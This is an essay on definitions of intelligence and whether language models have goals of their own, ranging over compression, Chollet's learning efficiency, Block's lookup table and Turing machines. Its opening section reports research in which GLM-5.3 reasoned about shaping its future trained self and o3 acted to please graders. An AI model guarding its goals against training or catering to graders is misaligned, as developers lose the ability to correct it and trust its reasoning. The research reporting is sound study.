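In October 2026, researchers at Apollo reading transcripts from routine tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, noticed that it sometimes considered how its present actions would affect later versions of itself. Højmark and Newman (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that it might reason that training could reinforce a bad action taken now and make similar actions more likely later. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be when deciding what to do. The tests didn't mention training or future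 models, and nobody had tried to bring the behaviour out. Apollo found it in only about one or two of every thousand runs, according to a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Misaligned!*.

Most of the goals discussed so far end with the task. If a system gave up something now to protect how it will behave after further training, it would have a goal that extends beyond the conversation, and the goal would be its own in the sense that no user had assigned it. GLM-5.3's written reasoning follows this pattern. Højmark and Newman give examples in which the model seemed to think it was protecting goals that its developers shared, but they warn that a model could protect bad goals by the same reasoning.

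How much the finding shows about GLM-5.3's goals depends on whether its written reasoning controls its actions, and models don't always act for the reasons they write down. In the o3 study, which used tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts, but their final actions catered to the grader in 39–42%. OpenAI has also found that, late in reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning about its tests can become so elaborate that researchers can't tell whether the model thinks it is being tested. To show that GLM-5.3 protects its goals, someone would have to change what it believes about training and see whether its actions change, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

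The role-play view offers another explanation. GLM-5.3's training data presumably included many texts about AI systems that scheme to survive training, and the model may simply imitate them once in a thousand runs. janus, whose essay set out that view, was unimpressed by the announcement and asked whether Apollo had really never seen a model do this before. Højmark and Newman think the reasoning more likely developed during reinforcement learning, from the model's habit of thinking about graders. The two explanations are compatible, since training on rewards can strengthen a pattern that first came from stories. Neither would show that the model has a single stable goal across runs.

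### Where the premise holds

The claim that a language model has no goals of its own is most defensible for a base model. A base model doesn't try to reach its training target, and the characters it produces have conflicting goals. Asking how the text would normally continue also usually predicts its output better than assuming that it wants something.

A chatbot has no goals between prompts, but it arguably has some while it replies. We can then predict its behavior from the user's request, much as we could from a goal. It also has a few tendencies that no user assigned, such as refusing to help with certain crimes however the request is worded. These are its own goals in a weak sense, because it keeps them whoever is asking, though a determined user can sometimes talk it out of them.

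A capable language-model agent has a goal by any definition under which Deep Blue had one. It works towards an assigned outcome, changes its methods when they fail, and may have a usable internal map of where the goal is. Whether it has stable goals of its own is still an open question, but the experiments with o3 are the best evidence so far that training can produce something like them.

The argument against goal-based definitions needs a system that clearly has intelligence but no goals, which is hard to find among language models. Base models come closest to lacking goals, but they answer questions only by luck or with careful prompting. Reasoning models answer far better, partly because of the kind of training that made o3 attend more to its grader.

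## Definitions of intelligence that leave goals out

A definition of intelligence that leaves out goals removes the need to find a language model that clearly has intelligence and clearly lacks goals, which is hard to do. Researchers have proposed measuring intelligence by how well a system predicts, how many human mental abilities it has, or how efficiently it learns. They can use any of these measures to score a base model or a chatbot without deciding whether it has goals of its own. But they still have to decide which predictions, answers or skills count as good, and that standard may itself amount to an assigned goal.

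### Why good prediction is short coding

The simplest of these definitions equates intelligence with the ability to predict. For text, the usual measure of this ability is how few bits it takes to store the text using the system's predictions.

Suppose two people have copies of the same language model, and one wants to send the other a text in as few bits as possible. They start with the interval from 0 to 1 and give every possible first token a share equal to its probability. The sender takes the share that belongs to the actual first token, divides it among the possible second tokens in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. If the text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the final share is 1/64 of the interval. Six binary digits can pick out one part in 64, so the message takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. The receiver runs the same model and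 reverses the steps. A model that gave 16 possible tokens equal probability at each step would leave a share of 1/4,096, and the same message would take 12 bits.

This method is called arithmetic coding. A token with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a whole text costs

bits = −log₂ P(x₁) − log₂ P(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

plus at most two bits of overhead. The shares must add up to 1, so a model can make some tokens cheap only by making others expensive. If it was confident of the wrong token and gave the actual one a probability of 1/1,024, that token costs 10 bits. Apart from the choice of units, this sum is the error that a training program reduces when it trains a base model.

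Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, proved that the connection also holds in reverse if the compressor keeps texts in order, so that an alphabetically earlier text always gets an earlier code. Any efficient compressor of this kind can be turned into an equally good next-token predictor. Without that condition, the connection probably breaks. For example, a text might contain a long, random-looking string computed from a secret key, followed by the key itself. A compressor can store only the key and recompute the string, but a predictor reading from left to right has to guess the string before it reaches the key. Mazor and colleagues prove that cases of this general kind exist if some calculations are easy to do and hard to reverse, as most cryptographers believe. "Intelligence is compression" and "intelligence is prediction" are therefore slightly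 different definitions, but the difference doesn't affect language models' scores because arithmetic coding keeps texts in order.

Language models do extremely well when intelligence is measured by text compression. Legg and Hutter describe Matt Mahoney's proposal to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with a compression test. In 2007, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people's guesses about what comes next corresponded to about 1 bit. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports 0.85 bits per byte (roughly one English character) for a language model on text from Wikipedia, against 2.58 for the common compression program gzip. The 2007 and 2025 figures come from different texts, so the comparison is loose, but a system that only predicts text has probably overtaken people at this task.

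*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tested 80 base models on 7,000 samples of newly published text, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, compressed the samples to 6.0% of their original size on average. It compressed C++ programs to 3.2% and English fiction to 9.2%, so fiction was much harder to predict. A model with half a billion parameters compressed the samples to only 9.9% overall.

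This way of testing has an advantage over reward-based tests because the score doesn't depend on whether the model follows instructions, cares about rewards or makes an effort. The tester reads the probabilities directly from the model, so a base model can't hide its ability the way a bored child can by ticking boxes at random.

A test of text prediction still has a standard of correctness, because it counts whatever token the writer used as right, even where the text is false. To score well on forum posts that name Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model has to predict the mistake. The tester also chooses the texts, and someone who cares about medicine will choose different ones from someone who cares about poetry. The test therefore still involves a goal, but the tester assigns it, and the model need not have that goal itself.

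### Compression and benchmark scores

Legg and Hutter doubted that a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose AI. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 language models on compression and on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. Models that used fewer bits per character had higher average scores, with a correlation of −0.93 (−1 would be an exact straight line). The link was weaker when the texts did not match the questions, for example when the researchers used compression of program code to predict general knowledge. In mathematics, three Qwen models scored higher than their compression predicted. Other evidence indicated that their training data had included some of the benchmark questions, so compression may have been the better measure of their ability.

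The relationship is not always a straight line. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested newer programming models on more languages and more kinds of task, and found that compression tracked the logarithm of the score. Equal savings in bits therefore go with equal percentage rises in the score, rather than equal numbers of points. They suggest that the earlier line was one end of this curve. The link has lasted for general models. Tan and colleagues found that models which compressed technical text better also tended to score higher on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

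Prediction also seems to prepare a model for tasks that require finding good moves. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to predict the moves in human chess games, then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. A model's prediction error after the first stage was a good predictor of how well it solved puzzles after the second. A language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

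These results make compression a good indicator of ability, but they don't show that compression is intelligence. If "intelligence" simply meant good compression, the researchers would not have needed to check compression against benchmark scores. They did so because they cared about getting answers right, and a benchmark score measures success at an assigned goal. Huang and colleagues justify using benchmarks by citing Hutter's goal-based definition.

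Huang and colleagues left fine-tuned models out of their main comparison because fine-tuning shifts a model from predicting arbitrary text towards answering queries. A compression-based definition would therefore probably rank a base model above the chatbot made from it. That ranking will seem strange to anyone who thinks of intelligence as answering well, because the chatbot gives more people correct answers.

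### Solomonoff's predictor and the C-Test

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of prediction, described an ideal predictor. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives each program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and combines their predictions using those weights. Suppose the data are 01010101, and that a 10-bit program alternates forever while a 16-bit program alternates four times and then prints only 1s. The shorter program predicts 0 and the longer one predicts 1. The shorter program has 64 times the weight, so with only these two, the predictor gives 0 a probability of 64/65, or about 98%. If the next digit is 1, the shorter program is ruled out and the predictor uses the longer one. Solomonoff's predictor eventually finds any regularity that a program can express, but no computer can run it in full.

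Predicting well is not quite the same as finding an explanation. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give the example of a physicist who takes a weighted average of the forecasts of Ptolemy, Newton and Einstein. The average may predict very well, but it is not a theory of how nature works. Hernández-Orallo had earlier defined intelligence as the ability to comprehend, meaning to find the one pattern that best accounts for the evidence, and had built the C-Test to measure it.

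Its questions look like those in an IQ test. An easy one asks what follows a, d, g, j, and the answer is m. A harder one asks what follows a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The letters in odd positions go backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and those in even positions go forwards two at a time (a, c, e), so the answer is g.

Hernández-Orallo calculated how hard each question was, unlike the writer of an ordinary IQ test. He used a measure of complexity devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the length of a program to the logarithm of the number of steps it takes to run. Including the running time makes the measure computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity. The two sequences above have complexities of 9 and 12. He also kept only sequences whose simplest explanation had no alternative of similar complexity, so that each question had one defensible answer. When people took the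 test, their scores correlated strongly with their scores on a conventional IQ test.

A language model can take the C-Test without any goal of its own, because the test involves continuing sequences, which the model already does. A formal rule determines the correct answer by simplicity, which leaves less to the tester's judgment than most exams do. But we may learn very little about a machine from a high score. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe showed that a specialised program could do reasonably well on some IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that the C-Test covers only part of intelligence.

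### More than an insightful spectator

Legg and Hutter arrange these ideas in a table. Their "passive" and "active" environments correspond to passive and interactive tasks.

| | Universal agent | Universal test |
|---|---|---|
| Passive environment | Solomonoff induction | C-Test |
| Active environment | AIXI | Universal intelligence |

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe later revised it to separate definitions from tests. They classify universal intelligence as a definition and put only a question mark where a practical test in active environments would go.

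Legg and Hutter's main objection to the C-Test is that it tests systems only in passive environments. They make the same complaint about a definition by Warren Smith, in which a system answers a series of computer-generated problems and may resubmit an answer to improve its score. They write that success in the real world requires being "more than an insightful spectator". Hernández-Orallo and Dowe agree that active environments demand more. A system needs to model its surroundings in both kinds of environment, but to act well it must also plan, attend to the right things and remember them.

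How much a spectator needs besides prediction to play a game well depends on what the spectator can predict. A chess commentator may be excellent at guessing the moves that two grandmasters will play and still not know how to punish a blunder that neither would make. A commentator who could predict what would follow from *any* move would need very little else to play well, once she was told which side she was on. AIXI has the same structure. The reward supplies its goal, and most of the rest is prediction by Solomonoff's method.

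Even the better commentator can't choose what evidence to collect. She can't find out which of two levers gives a reward, for example, unless somebody pulls one. A system that explores well chooses actions that reveal useful information about its surroundings, and no test on a fixed text can measure that ability. Legg and Hutter are right that spectators lack something that matters for success. Whether it is part of intelligence is a separate question, which they settle by defining intelligence as success.

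### Joseph Chen's addition of benefit

Joseph Chen thinks prediction is the best of the six existing definitions he reviews, but incomplete. He defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". He calls the second half gainability and divides it into thinking of possible actions and judging how valuable their results would be.

Chen uses examples to argue against defining intelligence by prediction alone. Weather-forecasting systems predict well, but most people don't call them intelligent. If two people both foresee rain and only one takes an umbrella, they are equally intelligent under such a definition. Chen also describes two people who foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls. The other reserves olive presses cheaply, rents them out at harvest time and makes a fortune. Chen concludes that the second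 person is more intelligent because she gained more from the same prediction.

The olive example does not show this clearly, because the two people made different predictions. The woman with the presses also foresaw that other people would need them, and her rival apparently didn't. If he had foreseen it too but couldn't afford a deposit, we would call him poorer, not less intelligent. Likewise, the person without an umbrella may be just as intelligent but enjoy the rain.

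Weather forecasting is a better case for Chen, but people may deny that forecasting systems are intelligent because the systems are so narrow. Suppose engineers connected one to a trading account, so that it bought electricity contracts before cold spells and used the profits to pay for its own computers. It would now benefit from its predictions. Few people who had denied that it was intelligent would change their minds, because it could still only predict the weather and trade in one market.

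Chen's addition restores goals in a stronger form than Legg and Hutter's, because the goals must be the subject's own. Legg and Hutter's calculation needs only a reward that somebody else has assigned. Chen says that an intelligent subject must have the *motivation* to gain benefits, and that its actual gains must come from acting on its predictions. The subject's own values determine what counts as a benefit, so someone who works hard for her family's sake can qualify even if she ends up worse off.

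Chen thinks current AI is strong at reactive prediction, a quick response to some stimulus, and weak at spontaneous prediction, which a system starts by itself and revises as it learns more. Reasoning models don't fit neatly into either category, because they begin only when prompted but then revise their ideas over many pages. Chen's definition also involves benefit. A chatbot that correctly explains a drug interaction helps the patient, but this counts toward its intelligence only if it values the patient's health. A tester would therefore have to settle whether the chatbot values anything before scoring it, a difficulty that defining intelligence by prediction alone avoids.

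Chen himself says that people should predict the outcome of a chess game equally well whether they are playing it or watching it on television. If so, researchers can measure how well a system predicts without knowing what it stands to gain, and separately report how well it uses its predictions.

### Lists of mental abilities

Another approach is to list the abilities that make up human intelligence and test for each one. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which human abilities tend to vary together. The ten domains on the list are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory,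 storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and processing speed.

Each domain counts for 10% of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both models did best in the domains that depend most on knowledge and were weakest at storing long-term memories. Because the domains are weighted equally, a system that stored nothing from one day to the next could score at most 90%. Both models are now several generations old, so the totals are more useful for illustrating the method than for judging the systems of late 2026.

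None of the ten domains covers wanting something or acting unprompted, so a chatbot loses no marks for lacking goals of its own. But each test question still assigns it a goal, because there are right answers to find. The choice of domains and weights also depends on what people want a system to do. Someone hiring a translator might give reading and writing half the marks, and a different choice could reverse the ranking of two models. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, which is a reasonable aim but still a judgement about what matters.

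Legg and Hutter point out that test batteries designed for people rely on the assumption that the test-taker is not just a collection of special-purpose methods for answering test questions. This is a safe assumption about a human or even an ape, but a computer might combine one program for number sequences with another for verbal analogies, do well on both, and be useless at everything else. Adding more tests helps, but someone has to decide which ones.

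In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues grade systems by performance and generality, without fixing a list of tasks. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" means the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. They compare systems only with people who have the relevant skill, so they would judge a system's English prose against that of fluent, literate adults. A system can reach a level in one narrow task, as Deep Blue reached Exceptional in chess, or across most non-physical tasks. In September 2023, they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as general systems at the lowest AI level, "Emerging", because the chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple programs but not at most other tasks.

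Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from performance, so an oracle that did nothing until asked could rate very high on performance and low on autonomy. The same oracle could never qualify as AGI under OpenAI's charter, whatever it knew, because the charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Shane Legg, one of Morris's co-authors, had helped write the best-known goal-based definition of intelligence 16 years earlier. Their paper is about AGI and doesn't withdraw that definition, but it shows that someone who accepts a goal-based definition can still find it useful to report autonomy separately.

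Goals remain explicit in the scheme. It calls for tests that use tasks people value, whether for money, art or companionship. It also requires a general system to have some skill at managing its own thinking, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help. Asking for help makes sense only when there is a goal to achieve, but that goal can be the user's.

### Learning efficiency

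François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected in 2019 to judging intelligence by skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge, so a high score may reveal more about their budget than about the system. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In a simplified form that leaves out how different the new tasks are from familiar ones:

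intelligence = skill gained / (experience + prior knowledge)

Suppose two systems learn to win 90% of their games at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20,000. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is far more intelligent under this definition, even though they now win equally often.

Joseph Chen says the definition assumes unlimited data and computing power, but the ratio makes sense only if experience is limited and counted. His objections are more useful. Children learn some things more easily than adults, so the definition seems to imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. The prior-knowledge term makes this worse, because adults bring more knowledge to most new tasks, which makes the denominator larger. Learning speed also changes as a person learns. One student may reach 90% quickly and then slow down, while another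 starts slowly and overtakes her, and the definition doesn't determine which is more intelligent until someone picks a finishing point.

Chen also argues that AI systems would rank far above people, since they can absorb hundreds of thousands of examples in a short time. That follows only if experience is measured in hours. People would rank higher if it were measured in examples, because a child learns to talk from far less language than a model reads in training.

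Critics often use that comparison against language models. Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues answered it in their *Nature* article, in a passage that a commenter quotes on Daily Nous. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a year. That is true of their chess, but if both now took up Go, most people would bet on the faster learner, and a natural reason for the bet is that she is more intelligent. The example shows only that skill doesn't depend on how someone acquired it, which Chollet would grant.

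The efficiency of a language model whose parameters no longer change depends on what counts as its learning. If training counts, its efficiency is low, because it acquired its great skill from an enormous amount of experience. But the training program adjusted the parameters, so the learner was arguably the whole system at the developer's data centre, and the finished model is that system's product.

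One could instead start counting experience when a conversation begins, and treat everything in the parameters as prior knowledge. The model can still learn from examples in its prompt. Suppose a chatbot wins 50% of its games of a new card game after reading the rules, and 70% after seeing the records of 20 games. It has gained one percentage point per recorded game. A second chatbot that wins 70% from the start and never improves scores zero, even though it is never worse than the first. Whatever the first chatbot learned disappears when the conversation ends, unless the surrounding program saves it.

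An oracle that already knew every answer would have no skill left to gain, so under Chollet's definition its answers would be the result of earlier intelligence, either its own or its makers'. The definition fits the ordinary idea that a quick learner is brighter than someone who has memorised an encyclopaedia. But people also call experts intelligent for what they can work out now, which fits the definition much less well.

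This definition still depends on goals indirectly. "Skill" means doing well at some task, so a tester must set a standard of success before she can measure how fast the system approaches it. Chollet's own ARC puzzles, including the interactive games in the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, have correct solutions. A system must also attempt the task to show any improvement, so the problem of the bored child applies here too.

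### The lookup table

Ned Block's imaginary machine is a problem for most of these definitions. Its builders list every sensible conversation up to some length and store a good reply for each point in each one. When a user types something, the machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the stored reply. It never reasons or calculates, yet it could pass the Turing test. Nobody could build it, because 30 possible characters make about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ strings of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block argues that such a machine is logically possible and plainly has no intelligence of its own.

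The philosopher Tim Maudlin used the example against Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues in a 2026 comment on Daily Nous. They define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks a system can do. Maudlin replied that a large enough table could do any of those tasks that involve typed questions and answers. He argued that only the people who programmed the table would be intelligent.

Maudlin also explained why we may still judge other people by their behaviour. We infer intelligence as the best explanation of what someone does, and a good inference uses everything we know. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance would no longer be enough if she learned that many people were making convincing fake fruit. Similarly, Maudlin says, we know that an unaided person produces answers in roughly the way we do and that a computer has a very different history. When another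 commenter asked whether good enough results alone could ever persuade him, he said no.

The lookup table would do very well on text-based tests of a list of mental abilities, and it could complete every sequence in the C-Test. It could store probabilities as easily as replies, so it could predict text as well as any language model. Morris and colleagues accept such results in principle, because they want to define AGI by what a system can do, regardless of the process it uses.

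Goal-based definitions have the same problem, because a table can serve as a policy. For example, a game might have two levers, one of which pays every time. A table for three rounds needs 21 entries: one for the opening move, four for the possible histories after one round (left or right, paid or not), and 16 for those after two. The entry for the history "left, not paid" is "right". Anyone watching would think the machine was exploring and then exploiting what it had found.

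Longer games need much longer tables, but nothing else changes. Because each environment in Legg and Hutter's sum gives a total reward of at most 1, very late rewards add almost nothing. If the number of possible signals is finite, a finite table can therefore come as close as anyone likes to the universal intelligence of any agent, even AIXI. Neither requiring interaction nor replacing prediction with success excludes the table. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence because they care only about how well a machine works.

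Other definitions handle this case better because they count what a system uses as well as what it achieves. David Dowe suggested adding a requirement to the Turing test that the machine hold a compressed representation of its subject, and a table of every conversation is about as uncompressed as a representation can be. Chollet's definition treats the table as prior knowledge, so the table's efficiency would be practically zero. Among goal-based definitions, Yudkowsky's also counts resources, since it divides optimization power by the resources a system uses. Published compression scores for language models don't account for resources in this way, because they leave out the size of the model. Gemma-4-31B has about 31 billion parameters, which take up some 60 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than the texts it compressed.

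One objection to the defence is that it would rank Legg and Hutter's clever rat above an equally capable person just because the rat has a smaller brain. A definition could avoid this by setting a resource limit that excludes the table, without scoring systems higher for using less than the limit allows.

Maudlin also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers without being larger than the visible universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Block's table shows that good answers don't *guarantee* intelligence, and Maudlin is right that the table's impossible size doesn't affect that point. But size does matter to what we should infer about a real machine, because by his own rule a good inference uses everything we know. A passage of just 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible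 versions, and 60 gigabytes can hold replies to almost none of them. A model that predicts newly published text well must be using patterns that apply beyond the texts it learned from. People can reasonably disagree about whether that amounts to intelligence, but the model can't be just looking up stored replies, as Block's machine does.

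## The comparison with computation and hardware limits

One argument for leaving agency out of the definition of intelligence is an analogy with computation. Every computer ever built has limited memory and speed, but the standard definition of computation mentions neither limit. Perhaps a definition of intelligence can likewise leave out agency, even though every clear example of intelligence before language models was a person or some other animal, and therefore an agent. The psychologists whose definitions Legg and Hutter collected could not have learned from those examples whether intelligence can exist without agency.

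Alan Turing reasoned in a similar way about electricity. People often thought it important that modern computers and nervous systems are both electrical, but Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called this a superstition. In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage had designed an entirely mechanical digital computer, with wheels and cards for its memory. It would have run about 100 times slower than the Manchester computer of 1950, but it could have carried out the same calculations, which showed that computation does not require electricity. Turing concluded that brains and computers both use electricity because it is good for fast signalling, and that it has no theoretical importance. On this argument, language models similarly show that intelligence does not require agency.

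### Turing's unlimited tape

In 1936, Turing asked what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper, and tried to keep only what the calculation needs. *Turing and Post on Computability* (Epstein and Carnielli, 1989) reprints the passage in which he explains his choices. People doing arithmetic use the page's two dimensions, but they can always write on a single line instead. Turing therefore called two-dimensional paper "no essential of computation" and replaced the page with a tape divided into squares.

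Turing kept some other limits. The person has a finite stock of symbols, because in an infinite stock some would look too alike to tell apart, and a finite number of "states of mind" for much the same reason. These limits matter little, since people can string symbols together and write down whatever is too complicated to keep in their heads. He removed only the limits that would have restricted what a person could eventually calculate, such as running out of paper.

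A Turing machine has a tape, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a fixed table of rules. Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation?*, explain that each rule applies to one combination of the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. The rule determines the symbol to write, the direction to move one square, and the next state.

Such a machine can check whether brackets nest properly, as they do in ([]) but not in ([)]. It moves right until it finds a closing bracket and crosses it out. Then it moves left to the nearest bracket that it hasn't crossed out. If this is an opening bracket of the same shape, the machine crosses it out too and goes back to looking for closing brackets. Otherwise it rejects the text. When no closing brackets remain, it accepts the text only if no opening brackets remain either. In ([)], the first closing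 bracket is round and the nearest bracket to its left is square, so the machine rejects the text. About two dozen rules are enough for text of any length.

A Turing machine's tape has to be as long as the job requires. Cockshott and Michaelson describe it as "unbounded, rather than infinite", because a machine that eventually stops has taken a finite number of steps and used a finite number of squares. In general, nobody can work out in advance how many it will need. Emil Post, who independently described a very similar machine in 1936, was uneasy about an infinite row of boxes because nobody could supply one. He suggested adding instructions for extending the row as the work proceeds.

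### A laptop that checks brackets

A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can store about 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits, so its memory can be in at most 2^(1.28 × 10¹¹) different states, a number with more than 38 billion digits. Leaving aside its disk and anything connected to it, the laptop is strictly a finite machine. So was the Manchester computer, which Turing calculated had about 10^50,000 states. He still called digital computers universal, and saw no theoretical difficulty in imagining one with unlimited memory.

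Suppose the laptop checks the brackets in a very long text, which it receives one character at a time. Its program keeps a list of the brackets that are still open, using one bit for each, 0 for round and 1 for square. Whenever a closing bracket arrives, the program compares it with the last item on the list and deletes that item if the two match. This works until nearly 128 billion brackets are open at once, when the laptop runs out of memory.

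Strictly speaking, no program can make this laptop check every possible text correctly. With two shapes of bracket, there are 2ᵈ possible lists of d open brackets. Once d is larger than the number of bits in memory, there are more lists than memory states, so two texts with different lists must leave the laptop in the same state. The laptop will then give the same answer for both texts whatever follows, even if the next brackets close one list correctly and not the other.

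Yet most people would say that the program checks brackets and that the laptop ran out of memory, not that the program was carrying out some other task that resembles checking brackets up to a depth of 128 billion. The ordinary description is better because it predicts that the same program will handle deeper nesting if someone installs more memory.

Leaving out the memory limit also improves the concept of computation on Carnap's test of fruitfulness, because it makes the concept more useful to theorists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* points out that if a physical computer is a finite version of a Turing machine, then no computer we could build can do what a Turing machine can't. For example, Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. This problem is solvable for the laptop treated strictly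 as a finite machine, because a program that receives no further input must stop or return to an earlier state within 2^(1.28 × 10¹¹) steps, and if it returns to an earlier state it will repeat forever. But nobody could wait that long, so programmers learn much more from the theorem about unlimited machines.

### Practical restrictions in a definition of intelligence

Legg and Hutter make a similar argument about intelligence. Warren Smith's definition scores a system on computer-generated problems, but only those in a class called P. A computer can solve these in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Sorting names is in P, because a simple method takes only about four times as long when the list doubles. Legg and Hutter accept that a tester might have practical reasons for this restriction, but see no reason to include it in "the very definition of intelligence".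 They imagine a breakthrough that lets agents solve some problems in NP, a class that includes problems whose answers are easy to check but may be hard to find. Such agents would surely be more intelligent, but their scores under Smith's definition would not reflect the new ability.

They apply the same reasoning to definitions that mention limited computing resources, and call such definitions "either superfluous, or wrong". If physics limits every possible system, the definition doesn't need to mention the limit. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computation, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

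One could turn Legg and Hutter's argument against their own starting point, the picture of an agent pursuing goals. If every intelligent system has to be an agent, a definition of intelligence needn't mention agency, and if some intelligent systems are not agents, a definition that requires agency is wrong.

The argument in this form would justify removing any condition from any definition. By the same reasoning, the definition of a triangle needn't mention three sides if every triangle has them, and shouldn't mention them if some triangles don't. Legg and Hutter's reasoning works for memory limits because those limits come from physics and have nothing to do with what people mean by "intelligence". Agency is different because the dispute is about whether it is part of that meaning. The argument also relies on people agreeing about which systems are intelligent. Hardly anyone would call a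 machine less intelligent because it had unlimited memory, but people disagree about whether an oracle with no goals is intelligent.

Legg and Hutter's own definition also depends partly on facts about the world. They include only environments that a computer could simulate, and defend this partly by arguing that no known physical law falls outside that class. They suggest building a new definition on a new model of computation if physicists discover a law that does. This restriction is less awkward than Smith's because it applies to the environments rather than to the system being tested.

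### Whether agency is part of the task

People who define intelligence as achieving goals will say that agency is part of what an intelligent system does, whereas memory is part of how a computer does it. On this view, agency is like steering in bus driving. Until recently, every bus driver had lungs and steered a bus, so a long run of examples could not have shown which feature was essential. A definition of bus driving can leave out lungs, as self-driving buses show, but not steering, because steering is part of what driving a bus is.

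Turing dropped two-dimensional paper because people can always do without it, which suggests testing whether intelligence can always do without agency. Suppose someone asked an oracle, "Given everything that has happened so far, what should someone who wants this outcome do next?" If its answers were always good, a person with no judgement of her own could do as well as the best agent by following them, while the oracle did all the thinking without pursuing any goal itself.

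A defender of goal-based definitions could reply that the oracle and the person together form an agent, so the example still contains one. That is a fair description of the pair, but the oracle supplies all of the pair's intelligence. The example therefore suggests that an intelligent system doesn't need goals of its own. But the question put to the oracle mentions an outcome that somebody wants, so a definition could still use goals assigned by someone else.

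Agency is more like electricity than like a memory limit, because a system that loses its agency can do less unaided, while a machine that loses its memory limit can do more. Without electricity, a computer is slower but can still compute the same things. A system without agency might lose only convenience, or it might lose some of its ability to think, depending partly on how much acting improves thinking.

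The Turing test, which Turing called the imitation game, separates some of these abilities. He wanted to keep physical abilities apart from intellectual ones, and saw no reason to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition. But the test is still interactive, because the interrogator can choose each question based on earlier answers. It also gives the machine a goal, which is to pass for human.

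### Wegner's argument about interaction

Computer scientists have also disputed whether the standard concept of computation leaves out too much. In the 1990s, Peter Wegner argued that Turing machines cannot describe interactive tasks such as driving home from work. A Turing machine starts with its whole input on the tape and receives nothing more until it has finished, while a driver has to respond to traffic that wasn't there when she set off. Wegner concluded that interactive systems can do things that no Turing machine can. If he was right, defining computation by what a machine that takes no input while it runs can do is a mistake similar to the one Legg and Hutter saw in testing intelligence only on passive tasks.

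In one of Wegner's examples, a person who knows nothing about chess plays two masters at once and scores half the points by copying each master's moves onto the other's board. Wegner used this to show how much a simple system can gain from its surroundings, but it also shows that a system can succeed at an interactive task with almost no intelligence of its own. A measure based only on her results would rate her a strong player, even though she could not play well without both masters' moves to copy.

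Cockshott and Michaelson, replying to later work by Wegner and Eugene Eberbach, deny that interaction adds computing power. They imagine recording every keystroke a computer receives over its working life. If an identical computer with the same program reads the recording from a tape, it will pass through the same states and give the same outputs. They also show how to turn a Turing machine into one that keeps its memory between tasks. They change its rules so that, instead of stopping, it returns to its starting state and reads the next input, leaving its working tape as it was. The result is still a Turing machine, although it never stops.

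The recording shows that each step was an ordinary computation, but it exists only because the interaction has already taken place. If the second computer had run a different program and replied differently, the people at the first keyboard would have typed something else. A chess player guessing the moves of a printed game differs in the same way from one facing a live opponent.

Scott Aaronson, in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, mocks Wegner's position by proposing a computer that can toast bread, which no Turing machine can do. A Turing machine can be connected to a communication device to hold a conversation, just as it can be connected to a toaster to make toast. In the comments, Aaronson agrees that Turing machines don't satisfactorily capture every fundamental aspect of computation, but says that people who want better ways to describe interaction needn't attack the standard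 theory. Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, trace the disagreement to Wegner's definition of computability, which differs markedly from the classical one.

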